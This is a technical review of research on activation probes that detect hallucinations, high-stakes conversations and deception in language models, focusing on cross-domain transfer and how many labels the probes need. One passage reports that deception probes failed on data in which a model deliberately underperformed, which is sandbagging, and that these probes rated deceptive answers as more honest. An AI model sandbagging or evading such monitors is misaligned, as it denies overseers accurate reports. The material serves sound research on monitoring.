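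In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-13B write news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions, each from a supplied set of facts. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each of about 10,600 outputs. The researchers trained probes on each task and tested them on all three. The table gives F1 for detecting outputs with at least one unsupported claim. The last column gives the F1 from flagging outputs at random, at the rate that maximises it.

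| Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on another task | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.67 (replies), 0.65 (restaurants) | 0.43 |
| Conversational replies | 0.93 | 0.84 (summaries), 0.81 (restaurants) | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.86 | 0.71 (replies), 0.06 (summaries) | 0.71 |

CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that their probes generalise poorly. This holds for restaurant descriptions, where the best probe trained in another domain did no better than random flagging. But on news summaries, a probe trained on conversational replies scored within 0.03 of one trained on summaries. The reply-trained probe's score fell from 0.93 on replies to 0.67 on summaries, mostly because summaries are harder to judge.

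The F1 score of 0.06 alone doesn't show whether the probe ranked the restaurant descriptions badly or only used the wrong threshold. A score that low probably means that the probe flagged almost nothing. Only 28% of the news summaries contained an unsupported claim, compared with 54% of the restaurant descriptions, so a threshold learned on the summaries may have been far too strict for the descriptions. If the probe still ranked the descriptions sensibly, a small number of restaurant labels would have been enough to reset the threshold.

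CH-Wang and colleagues also kept the task fixed and changed where the errors came from. For replies and restaurant descriptions, they planted errors by altering the supplied facts so that an existing human-written text no longer matched them. Probes trained on these planted errors were much worse at finding Llama-2-13B's own errors than probes trained on the model's own errors. F1 was 0.83 instead of 0.94 on replies, and 0.71 instead of 0.90 on restaurant descriptions. The training sets were the same size, so a shortage of examples can't explain the difference. Transfer in the opposite direction worked better on these two tasks. Probes trained on the model's own errors found planted errors with an F1 of 0.90 on replies and 0.94 on restaurant descriptions.

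A year later, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested transfer among ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and common-sense puzzles. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and labelled most of each model's answers by automatically comparing them with an answer key. Their probes read the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

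Orgad and colleagues found that most probes beat chance when tested outside their training domain, but that they rarely beat a baseline that needs no probe, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a candidate token before converting the scores to probabilities, so this baseline reflects the token the model was least confident about. The probes' above-chance results are therefore weaker evidence for a general signal of truth than they first appear.

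In-domain probes did beat it, by margins that varied with the task and the model:

| Model and dataset | In-domain probe, AUROC | Lowest logit, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, maths | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Winobias | 0.93 | 0.61 |

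Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes lead a model to misread a pronoun. Labels turn a nearly useless signal into a good one on that dataset, but on trivia with Llama-3-8B-Instruct they add only 0.04 to the score from the logits alone.

The method of Orgad and colleagues also makes transfer look easier than it would be in practice. They chose the layer and token for each test dataset using that dataset's labels. They also counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as a success, by scoring it at 1 minus its AUROC. Someone without target labels could not tell that the probe needed reversing.

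### More datasets or more examples

Liu and colleagues reported one of the clearest failures to transfer. Using Llama-2-7B-chat, they tested the TruthfulQA probes described earlier on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 54.4% for logistic regression and from 77.1% to 50.7% for the mean-difference probe. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 63% both on TruthfulQA and on the other datasets. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA gave 56.5% on the other datasets, only slightly better than logistic regression, so the probes' linearity wasn't the main problem.

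They then replaced the single training set with 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task. The same eight datasets, covering factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion, again served as the test. Liu and colleagues compared three training mixtures:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean-difference probe |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks only | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Plus other datasets from the same task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
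| Plus the test dataset's own training examples | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Training on more varied datasets raised the logistic probe's accuracy by about 15 points without any labels from the test datasets. Including other datasets from the same task added another 2 points, and including the test dataset's own examples added nearly 8 more. Those examples made little difference to the mean-difference probe, because one more dataset among dozens can barely change the class averages that determine its direction. To benefit from a modest in-domain set, a developer would have to give it more weight or train on it separately.

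The averages hide large differences between datasets. In-domain examples raised the logistic probe's accuracy by about 3 points on TriviaQA and 26 points on XSum, a collection of news summaries. Some of the larger gains may reflect little improvement in detecting truth. In many text-generation datasets, GPT wrote the false answers, while the correct ones came from the original reference texts. A probe trained on such a dataset could learn to recognise GPT's style and would then do very well on test examples built the same way.

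The number of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples. Training on 10 examples per dataset (about 410 in total) gave cross-task accuracy comparable to training on 800 per dataset (up to 32,800 in total). In the previous section's terms, more examples from one source reduce sampling error but don't change the angle between source and target.

However, that result required more than 10 labels per training dataset. Choosing the attention heads, as described earlier, normally takes 100 validation examples per dataset, or 4,100 labels across the 41 datasets. Only the number of labels for fitting the weights fell, to 410. All of these labels are cheap to collect for someone with ready-made answer keys, but they would be expensive for a clinic that needed physicians to label 41 kinds of text.

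The probes' advantage over simpler methods is also smaller than the 15-point gain suggests. Asking Llama-2-7B-chat about each answer gave 64.8% in the cross-task setting, about 5 points below the probes. On Llama-2-13B-chat, the better probe reached 73.9%, compared with 72.7% for asking. The gap was much larger on Mistral-7B, where the mean-difference probe reached 77.1% and the best alternative reached 64.3%. However, Mistral-7B was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so asking it questions may have been an especially weak baseline.

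### Directions that differ between tasks

Transfer could fail because each task uses a different direction in the space of activations. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their seven datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. An LLM judge labelled each model answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

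Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test factual recall, but not between these datasets and the biology and mathematics ones. The biology result matters for a clinic because those questions also ask for facts. Testing factual recall in both domains was evidently not enough for probes to transfer.

The researchers measured how similar two probes were by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

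cosine = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

A cosine of 1 means that two probes point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Most pairs of datasets fell below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7. Across pairs, the cosine correlated at 0.59 with how well the borrowed probe did relative to an in-domain one, so it accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

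That supports a link between geometry and transfer, but the word "orthogonal" overstates it. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, at which the probe in the previous section's Gaussian example still classified 84% of replies correctly. Sampling error also lowers the cosine. In the same example, with the 3,584 dimensions of the main model here, two mean-difference probes trained on separate sets of 1,000 examples from the same domain would have a cosine of only about 0.53, although each would be about 93% accurate. Interpreting a low cosine between datasets would therefore require comparing it with the cosine between two halves of the same dataset.

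Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different entries of the activation vector. This lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because when several entries carry the same information, such a penalty tends to keep one and discard the rest, and small differences in the data can change which one it keeps.

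Their experiments on mixtures are more persuasive because they measure performance. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. The researchers then used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted combination of the other six probes. This also fell short, so the missing direction was not a blend of the other six. A more flexible network with 16 specialised sub-probes, trained on the other six datasets, did no better than the single linear probe.

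Yet one linear probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the specialised probes on every dataset. Adding up the seven separate weight vectors worked about as well. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a single vector can combine many nearly independent directions with little interference. So the joint error (λ in the previous section) can be low even when transfer is very poor. One probe can serve all seven domains, but developers can't find it without labels from each. For the same reason, success across many datasets that were all in the training mixture is weak evidence of a general signal, which can only be tested on tasks left out of the mixture.

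Thresholds also transferred badly. Azizian and colleagues tried to ensure that a probe trained on six tasks would accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a seventh. With standard conformal prediction, the probe accepted 25% on average, but 47% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious version designed for multiple tasks cut the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 56% for the standard version.

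### Shortcuts in the training data

Real datasets can contain shortcuts like the one in the invented example of a probe that learns to detect short replies. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model responses in which people have marked the unsupported claims. The responses answer questions, summarise news or describe a business from structured data. Unsupported claims appeared in 86% of Llama-2-7B's business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

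Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, without using the response. It had an AUROC of 0.712, about the same as several published detectors. A probe can easily apply the same rule, because the prompts for business descriptions contain data in JSON, a format full of brackets and field names. When the researchers trained a linear probe to recognise those prompts, it made no ranking errors.

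Their logistic regression probe for hallucinations scored 0.795 on RAGTruth as a whole. On each kind of task separately, where the shortcut doesn't help, the same method scored between 0.638 and 0.690. When they trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored 0.514. Much of the apparent loss of 0.28 is therefore performance that never came from detecting hallucinations. Measured from the separate task scores, the loss is about 0.15.

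The probe still scored only 0.509 on SQuAD when trained on just RAGTruth's question-answering responses, which most resemble SQuAD. The other detectors in the comparison also scored close to chance on SQuAD when trained on all of RAGTruth. Settings tuned on one dataset can also fail to transfer to another. ReDeEP, a detector that combines attention patterns with changes inside the model's layers, scored 0.622 on the Dolly dataset with settings tuned on Dolly, but 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

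Shortcuts can also make a probe rank examples backwards. A small, informal experiment on deception used three datasets released by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 when probes were tested on the dataset they were trained on, and 0.47 when they were tested on a different one. The lower average includes probes trained on role-play dialogues, which consistently scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on multiple-choice tests in which a model had deliberately underperformed. These probes usually rated the deceptive answers as more honest than the honest ones.

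Multiplying those scores by −1 would have produced a fairly good detector, but no one could have known to do this without labels from the multiple-choice data. The experiment doesn't establish why the ranking reversed. Format is an obvious possible explanation, since the role-play data consist of free-form conversation and the other set consists of short answers to fixed options. A single larger model wrote all the responses and the five smaller models only read them, so the result may not hold for larger models that read their own deceptive answers.

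### Is there a general signal of truth?

CH-Wang and colleagues saw two possible explanations for their results, and later experiments give evidence about both. Language models may have no consistent internal signal of error, in which case every new kind of task needs its own labels. Or they may have one, but a probe trained on only one or two datasets misses it because it picks up features peculiar to those datasets. In that case, training on a large and varied mixture should let the probe find the common signal.

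The jump from 54.4% to about 70% in Liu and colleagues' experiments favours the quirks explanation, since the test datasets stayed the same and only the training mixture changed. But TruthfulQA is an unusual starting point. A probe trained on popular misconceptions could learn to mark familiar-sounding answers as false, when such answers are often right on ordinary trivia, so almost any broad mixture might improve on it.

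Azizian and colleagues present their results as evidence against this remedy, because training on six other tasks didn't close the gap. But their results conflict with Liu and colleagues' less than the conclusions do, because the two papers use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compare a varied mixture with a single bad training set and find that the mixture does much better. Azizian and colleagues compare a smaller mixture with training on the target itself, and the mixture falls well short. Liu and colleagues' own figures also show a shortfall, of about 10 points for logistic regression, so labels from the target domain still help even when the training mixture is varied.

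Some of what transfers may be ordinary confidence. Orgad and colleagues found little transfer beyond what the logits already provided. Liu and colleagues' probes scored about 8 to 10 points higher than a baseline that used the probability of the whole answer, but that baseline was weaker than one based only on the tokens of the exact answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, averaging the logits over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.60, while the lowest logit in the exact answer gave 0.75. It is therefore unclear how much of the probes' advantage would remain against a stronger baseline.

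Azizian and colleagues recount that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who developed SAPLMA in 2023, trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects and successfully used them to judge statements about another. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later repeated the set-up with negated statements, accuracy fell by roughly 20 points, a larger drop than the change of subject had caused. A probe that had found the model's general representation of truth should have handled negation easily, so this one had apparently learned something closer to "true and phrased positively".

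The evidence fits best with several partly shared signals, each covering a family of similar tasks, as Orgad and colleagues propose. They found that probes transferred among factual-recall datasets and among tasks that require common sense. Azizian and colleagues also found transfer among factual-recall datasets, using different models and partly different data. These groupings would be hard to explain if tasks shared no signals, and the isolation of mathematics and biology would be hard to explain if all tasks shared one. But the boundaries of the families aren't known, so a clinic can't tell from a description of its task which family it belongs to. Orgad and colleagues couldn't explain, for example, why probes trained on trivia transferred to mathematics better than the reverse.

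### What a change of dataset mixes together

Most of these experiments change many things at once. When a probe trained on news summaries fails on restaurant descriptions, the topic has changed, but so have the length of the source material, the prompt format, the share of outputs with errors and the definition of an error.

The same label can have different definitions in different domains. CH-Wang and colleagues instructed annotators of conversational replies to ignore an opinion that accompanied supported facts, but to mark the whole reply as hallucinated if it contained only an opinion. For restaurants, annotators had to mark "1 out of 5" as an error if the supplied data gave the rating as "low". A probe that learned the conversational rule perfectly would still make mistakes under the restaurant rule. The researchers suggest that mismatched annotation instructions may also explain their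 worst result on planted errors. A probe trained on Llama-2-13B's own errors in news summaries had an F1 of 0.17 on errors that another team had planted under different instructions.

The move from RAGTruth to SQuAD also changes the labelling rule. People marked unsupported passages in RAGTruth, whereas Dubanowska and colleagues had Llama-3-70B decide whether each SQuAD answer agreed with a reference. An answer can contain an unsupported detail and still agree with the reference on the main point, so some of the probe's errors on SQuAD could be correct under RAGTruth's rule.

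Different labelling rules can't explain every failure. Azizian and colleagues used the same kind of judge and reference answer for all seven datasets, and transfer still failed for most pairs. They measured transfer with AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold or the share of errors in the test set, so these can't explain the failures either. Differences in topic, format, the kind of reasoning required or the share of errors in the training data could still be causes, but the experiments don't distinguish between them.

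Researchers could separate the causes by changing one feature at a time. They could put the same questions in free-form and multiple-choice formats, ask annotators to label the same answers under both rules, or select examples so that errors are equally common in both datasets. Each comparison would need its own labels, but the results would show which kinds of existing data a developer could safely reuse. If format were the main obstacle, for instance, a clinic could rewrite an existing medical question set in the style of its chatbot and keep the old labels.

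A clinic that only wants to know whether a borrowed probe works can skip this and test the probe on its own replies, though a small test can detect only a large failure. With 200 labelled replies, 20 of which contain errors, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.12. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful probe from one that has fallen to chance, as several did here, but not to show whether training on local labels would add another 0.05.

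## Experiments that vary the number of labelled examples

A learning curve plots a probe's performance against its number of training examples, so a developer can use it to estimate how much another hundred labels would improve the probe. Researchers draw one by training the same probe on larger and larger sets and testing every version on the same examples. Most of the curves below start from synthetic data, because developers rarely have many labelled examples of the conversations they want to detect, and a language model can write thousands in an afternoon.

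### Eight thousand synthetic conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples. Asking it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages didn't work well, because it relied on a few telltale words. They therefore had it first write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, that shared a topic and a type of user. In the high-stakes half of one pair, a teacher and her students find dead fish near a chemical plant that is illegally dumping waste. In the low-stakes half, a class loses interest in its compost project.

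GPT-4o then wrote one message for each situation, following instructions on tone, length, style and language, and kept the two messages as similar as the situations allowed. It also rated every message from 1 to 10 for stakes and for its own confidence. The researchers dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also trained a classifier that used only word counts, and removed messages whose label was obvious from words such as "crisis" or "minor". Some of these cues remained. One trained probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

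McKenzie and colleagues built their test sets from six existing datasets. They had GPT-4o rate the texts in the same way, discarded the ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. Most of these texts look quite different from the synthetic messages, which average 99 tokens.

| Test set | Contents | Test examples | Average tokens | Human agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
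| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 89% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts designed to draw out harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 | 75% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool-using assistants | 734 | 804 | 87% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 | 93% |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 92% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 84% |

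The researchers rated about 20 examples per dataset themselves. Overall, they agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. GPT-4o's labels were therefore no more idiosyncratic than a person's, at least on the clear cases that remained after filtering.

The reader model was Llama-3.3-70B, and the probes read layer 31 of 80. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of turning one vector per token into a single score. A probe can use only the last token, take the highest-scoring token, or take the highest average over 40 consecutive tokens. The three designs that did best all use the whole conversation. With aᵢ for the activations of token i, they compute

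mean: (1/S) Σ θ·aᵢ, over S tokens

softmax: Σ wᵢ (θ·aᵢ), with weights wᵢ proportional to exp(θ·aᵢ/5)

attention: Σ wᵢ (v·aᵢ), with weights wᵢ proportional to exp(q·aᵢ)

The softmax probe gives more weight to tokens that score highly. The attention probe learns two vectors, q to weight the tokens and v to score them. This extra flexibility requires more data. Among probes trained on subsets of the synthetic messages, the mean probe did best on small subsets, and the other two overtook it only above a minimum amount of training data.

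The attention probe trained on the full synthetic set had a mean AUROC of 0.916 over the six test sets and more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best LLM baseline caught 55%. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the best probe's flags would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using such probes as a first filter and having a stronger model or a person review the flagged conversations.

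### Adding examples from the domain of use

Four of the six test sets came with development examples, which are labelled examples from the same source that don't appear in the test. For each of these sets, the researchers took a probe trained on the synthetic messages and trained it further on a small number of development examples, half of them high-stakes. In a post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 such examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. The chance of ranking a random high-stakes conversation below a random low-stakes one therefore fell by about a third with 32 examples and by about two thirds with 256. If labels cost $8 each, as in the earlier estimate for physicians, 32 examples would cost about $260 and 256 would cost about $2,050.

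Probes trained on the development examples alone, without the synthetic messages, did much worse when there were few examples and somewhat worse even with 256. This fits the Gaussian example earlier in the report, in which a large set from a similar source was as informative as several thousand in-domain labels. McKenzie and colleagues also trained on both sets at once, with each development example repeated five times. This worked slightly less well than training on the synthetic messages first and the development examples afterwards. Even with the repetition, 32 examples make up only 2% of the mixture, so they may have had too little weight to make much difference, like the in-domain examples that barely changed Liu and colleagues' mean-difference probe.

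McKenzie and colleagues report that the probe with 256 examples outperformed every prompted model, including Llama-3.3-70B. The size of its lead over Llama is unclear, because they give Llama's mean AUROC over all six test sets as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. They didn't fine-tune any of the LLM baselines on the development examples, so we can't tell from this experiment whether probes make better use of a few labels than larger classifiers do.

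### Learning curves for three concepts

The high-stakes concept might be unusually easy for a probe to learn. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compares three concepts using the same type of probe and the same procedure. The first is McKenzie and colleagues' "high-stakes" concept, with the four test sets that have development examples. The second, "harmful", is whether following an assistant's reply could injure someone, and it also has four test sets. The third, "instruction", is whether a reply does what the user asked. Its six test sets each focus on one kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document, or answering the previous question again.

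Four language models generated the training data, each under two prompts. The general prompt defined the concept and gave one example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these examples, with eight random draws at each size, and repeated the experiment with four reader models. The table gives mean AUROC for the main reader model, Gemma-3-27B. The rows for synthetic data are averages over the four generators under the detailed prompt, and the rows for real data come from probes trained on development examples.

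| Concept | Training data | 10 examples | 80 | 170 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Synthetic | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 (590) |
| High-stakes | Real | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 (590) |
| Harmful | Synthetic | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 (590) |
| Harmful | Real | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 (170) |
| Instruction | Synthetic | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.84 (590) |
| Instruction | Real | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 (300) |

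For high-stakes conversations, 80 synthetic examples worked nearly as well as 590. They also did about as well as McKenzie and colleagues' 8,000 on the same four test sets, although the reader models differed. A likely reason is that the detailed prompt described the test conversations to the generators. With the general prompt, even 590 examples gave an average of only 0.88. A developer can describe a domain in one paragraph without any labels, so it is worth doing this before paying for anything.

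To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

where A(n) is the AUROC with n training examples, L is the level at which the curve starts, U is the level it is heading for and k controls its steepness. The remaining number, m, is the half-gain size. When n = m, the denominator is 2 and the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes, 22 for harmful and 164 for instruction.

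A half-gain size understates the number of examples that a developer would want. With k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times that number, which is about 200 examples for a half-gain size of 22 and 1,500 for one of 164. The medians are more reliable than the estimates for individual curves. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for m spanned more than a factor of ten, because a curve still rising at 590 examples could level off soon or rise slowly to a higher level.

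The choice of concept accounted for about a third of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale), while the generator, the reader model and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than a tenth. The generator mattered more for the instruction concept, where it accounted for about as much of the variation as the choice of test set. The instruction probe's AUROC rose from 0.72 at 80 examples to 0.93 at 590 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated the examples, but only from 0.60 to 0.71 when Nemotron-3-Ultra did.

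The benefit of more examples also depended on the reader model. On Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the four, instruction probes gained only 0.06 AUROC between 10 and 590 examples. On the two mid-sized readers, they were still improving at the largest number of examples.

It would help to know a concept's half-gain size before generating any data. Checkervarty tested 118 measurable properties of the test sets' activations, such as how far apart the two classes lie, and none predicted the half-gain size better than knowing the concept. Changing the probe's input does not reliably reduce the number of examples needed either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a long list of features, most of them zero and each meant to represent one concept. Across 113 classification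 tasks, adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods gave no average improvement at any training set size tested, from 2 to 1,024 examples.

### When one kind of conversation covers another

The instruction concept has six test sets and the other concepts have four each, so its probes might need more data just because they have more kinds of conversation to learn. To test this, Checkervarty sorted the training examples by kind, meaning the test set each was written for or drawn from. For every test set, he plotted three learning curves: one for probes trained on examples of its own kind, one for probes trained on the whole mixture, and one for probes trained on the mixture without its own kind.

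| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind only (synthetic / real) | Half-gain size, whole mixture (synthetic / real) | Share of the gain kept without the own kind (synthetic / real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 95% / 95% |
| Harmful | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 90% / 76% |
| Instruction | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 67% / 51% |

When all the training examples are of a single kind, the three concepts are almost equally easy to learn, with median half-gain sizes of 7 to 17. The concepts differ in how much examples of one kind help with another. A probe trained to detect high-stakes medical reports already does well on high-stakes chatbot conversations, whereas training on unjustified refusals helps little in detecting replies that contradict a document. In a mixture of six equally common kinds, only one example in six matches the kind in a given test set, so the probe needs six times as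 many examples if the other five kinds don't help. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction and the other concepts to this effect on synthetic data and 66% on real data, with the gap again measured on a logarithmic scale.

The kinds were about equally close together in activation space under all three concepts, and the directions that separate the classes within each kind were nearly orthogonal to each other. Yet the direction for one kind of high-stakes conversation classified the other kinds' synthetic examples with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for instruction. This is further reason to doubt that the low cosines Azizian and colleagues found between tasks are enough to show that probes can't transfer.

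Advice on collecting data has tended to favour breadth (more kinds of example) over depth (more examples of each kind). One reason is that 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Half-gain sizes of 7 to 17 per kind are fairly consistent with that finding. Checkervarty adds that breadth matters more for some concepts than for others. A developer who leaves out one kind of high-stakes conversation loses about 5% of the gain on that kind, compared with a third to a half for one kind of instruction failure.

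### A rule for sizing the training set

Checkervarty turns these results into a rule for developers who haven't yet seen any real conversations. It estimates a multiplier R, which is the half-gain size of the whole mixture divided by the half-gain size for one kind alone:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds of conversation that the concept covers. T is the transfer AUROC, found by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. If transfer is perfect, T and R are both 1, because any example is as good as any other. If a probe trained on one kind does no better than chance on the others, T is 0.5 and R equals K. Between these two cases, the rule makes R a linear function of T.

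For instruction, with K = 6 and T = 0.80 on synthetic examples,

R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0

whereas the measured median was 6.3. For high-stakes, with K = 4 and T = 0.98,

R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.12

compared with a measured 1.3. The rule does better when T comes from real examples:

| Concept | T, synthetic | Rule | Measured | T, real | Rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes (K = 4) | 0.98 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
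| Harmful (K = 4) | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Instruction (K = 6) | 0.80 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 0.59 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Synthetic examples make transfer look easier than it is, possibly because one generator writes all the kinds in a similar style. A developer without real data therefore gets a multiplier that is too low, and the error is largest for the concept that needs the most data. The median half-gain size for one kind of instruction example was 11, so the rule predicts about 33 for the mixture, but the measured median was 117. (Multiplying medians accounts for part of the difference.)

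For single test sets, the rule came within a factor of two of the measured R on 12 of 14 with real examples and on 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. That is only one more in each group than guessing R = 2.5 every time, a value chosen here with hindsight, which would have succeeded on 11 of the 14 and 7 of the 13. The rule did put the three concepts in the right order, which is the use Checkervarty recommends, but three is a small number to test it on.

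A clinic could still use it to estimate roughly how many labelled examples to collect. Suppose its chatbot's replies fall into five kinds, such as doses, symptoms and referrals, and a probe trained on one kind scores 0.70 on the others. Then R is 3.4, and a half-gain size of 7 to 17 examples per kind becomes 24 to 58 for the mixture. With k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain would take about 210 to 520 examples. But medical correctness was not among the three concepts and could be harder to learn, even within a single kind.

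### Why more synthetic examples don't close the gap

Checkervarty estimated the best a probe could do on each concept by training and testing probes on separate parts of the test data. This gave ceilings of about 0.98 for all three concepts. The fitted curves reached 0.99 to 1.00 with real examples of the same kind as the test set. With synthetic examples of that kind, they levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and instruction was the lowest.

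As with any other mismatched source, if a generator misrepresents a kind of conversation, adding more of its examples will not correct the error. Extra examples can even make the probe worse, because it learns the quirks of the generator's text more thoroughly. With Llama-3.3-70B as the generator and the general prompt, the AUROC of instruction probes peaked at 0.78 with 80 examples and fell to 0.71 with 590.

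For one of the harmful test sets, drawn from Anthropic's chatbot data, every generator produced examples that trained a worse probe than the examples it produced for a different test set. When Checkervarty used real examples instead, those of the test set's own kind were the most useful, so the problem was with the synthetic examples.

Better prompts could raise AUROC. For six test sets, Claude Opus 5 read both the development and test examples and wrote five prompts for each set. On the set where these prompts differed most, the best gave an AUROC 0.23 higher than the worst. Prompts that stayed close to the test set had nearly the same half-gain size. Because Claude had read the test examples, a developer shouldn't expect the same gain from prompts based on a small sample. A single sentence about the test set often did nearly as well as the detailed prompt, but it failed when it left out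 something that the label depended on. On questions about texts that a language model had exaggerated, the one-sentence prompt lowered AUROC by 0.23.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found a similar limit on a simpler task. They trained probes to detect spam on 1 to 10 real spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, then had GPT-4o-mini write more spam in the same style as the real examples. Doubling the number of spam emails this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number 10-fold or 20-fold made performance worse, particularly when they started with very few real emails. Some of the synthetic emails were near-copies of one another. Performance fell most for probes that compare an email with the average of each class, presumably because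 hundreds of similar emails shift the average towards GPT-4o-mini's style.

In the same experiments, extra negative examples helped only when positive ones were very scarce. With 1 to 10 spam emails, training on all 1,750 ordinary emails gave an AUROC 0.045 higher than training on equal numbers of each. With 50 to 150 spam emails, it made no difference. The formula for unequal classes given earlier suggests why the benefit is limited. With five positives, increasing the negatives from five to 1,750 only raises the equivalent number of evenly split labels from 10 to 20. A clinic would gain less from extra negatives than Tyagi and Heimersheim did if its physicians had to check every correct reply used as one.

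### Real labels behind the synthetic curves

In Checkervarty's synthetic curves, even a probe "trained on 10 synthetic examples" depended on hundreds of real labelled examples, which the horizontal axes leave out. Training a probe takes repeated passes over the data, and after too many passes the probe memorises the examples. He decided when to stop by testing each probe on the real development set for its concept, which held 1,908 labelled examples for high-stakes, 290 for harmful and 404 for instruction.

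A clinic would pay about $3,200 for 404 labels at $8 each, and it would do better to train on them than to use them as a development set. The instruction probe had an AUROC of 0.97 with 300 real examples, and 0.93 with 590 synthetic examples from the best of the four generators. A much smaller development set might be enough to choose a stopping point, but Checkervarty didn't vary its size. McKenzie and colleagues picked the attention probe using the same 1,908 high-stakes examples, although two of their six test sets had no part in that choice. Tyagi and Heimersheim came closest to real scarcity. They fixed their main settings in advance because, they reasoned, someone with only a few positive examples couldn't spare any for tuning.

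Language models also supplied or checked most of the labels. GPT-4o labelled the high-stakes test and development sets. For the harmful and instruction sets, Checkervarty kept only examples on which two LLM judgements agreed with the intended label, and he reports checking 30 to 40% of these by hand. Real training examples therefore had the same labeller as the test examples, and they also shared quirks such as refusals written from a template. Some of the advantage of real examples over synthetic ones may come from probes learning those quirks. When Claude Opus 5 re-examined disputed labels in two of the test sets, it rejected about a fifth in one and a sixth in the other.

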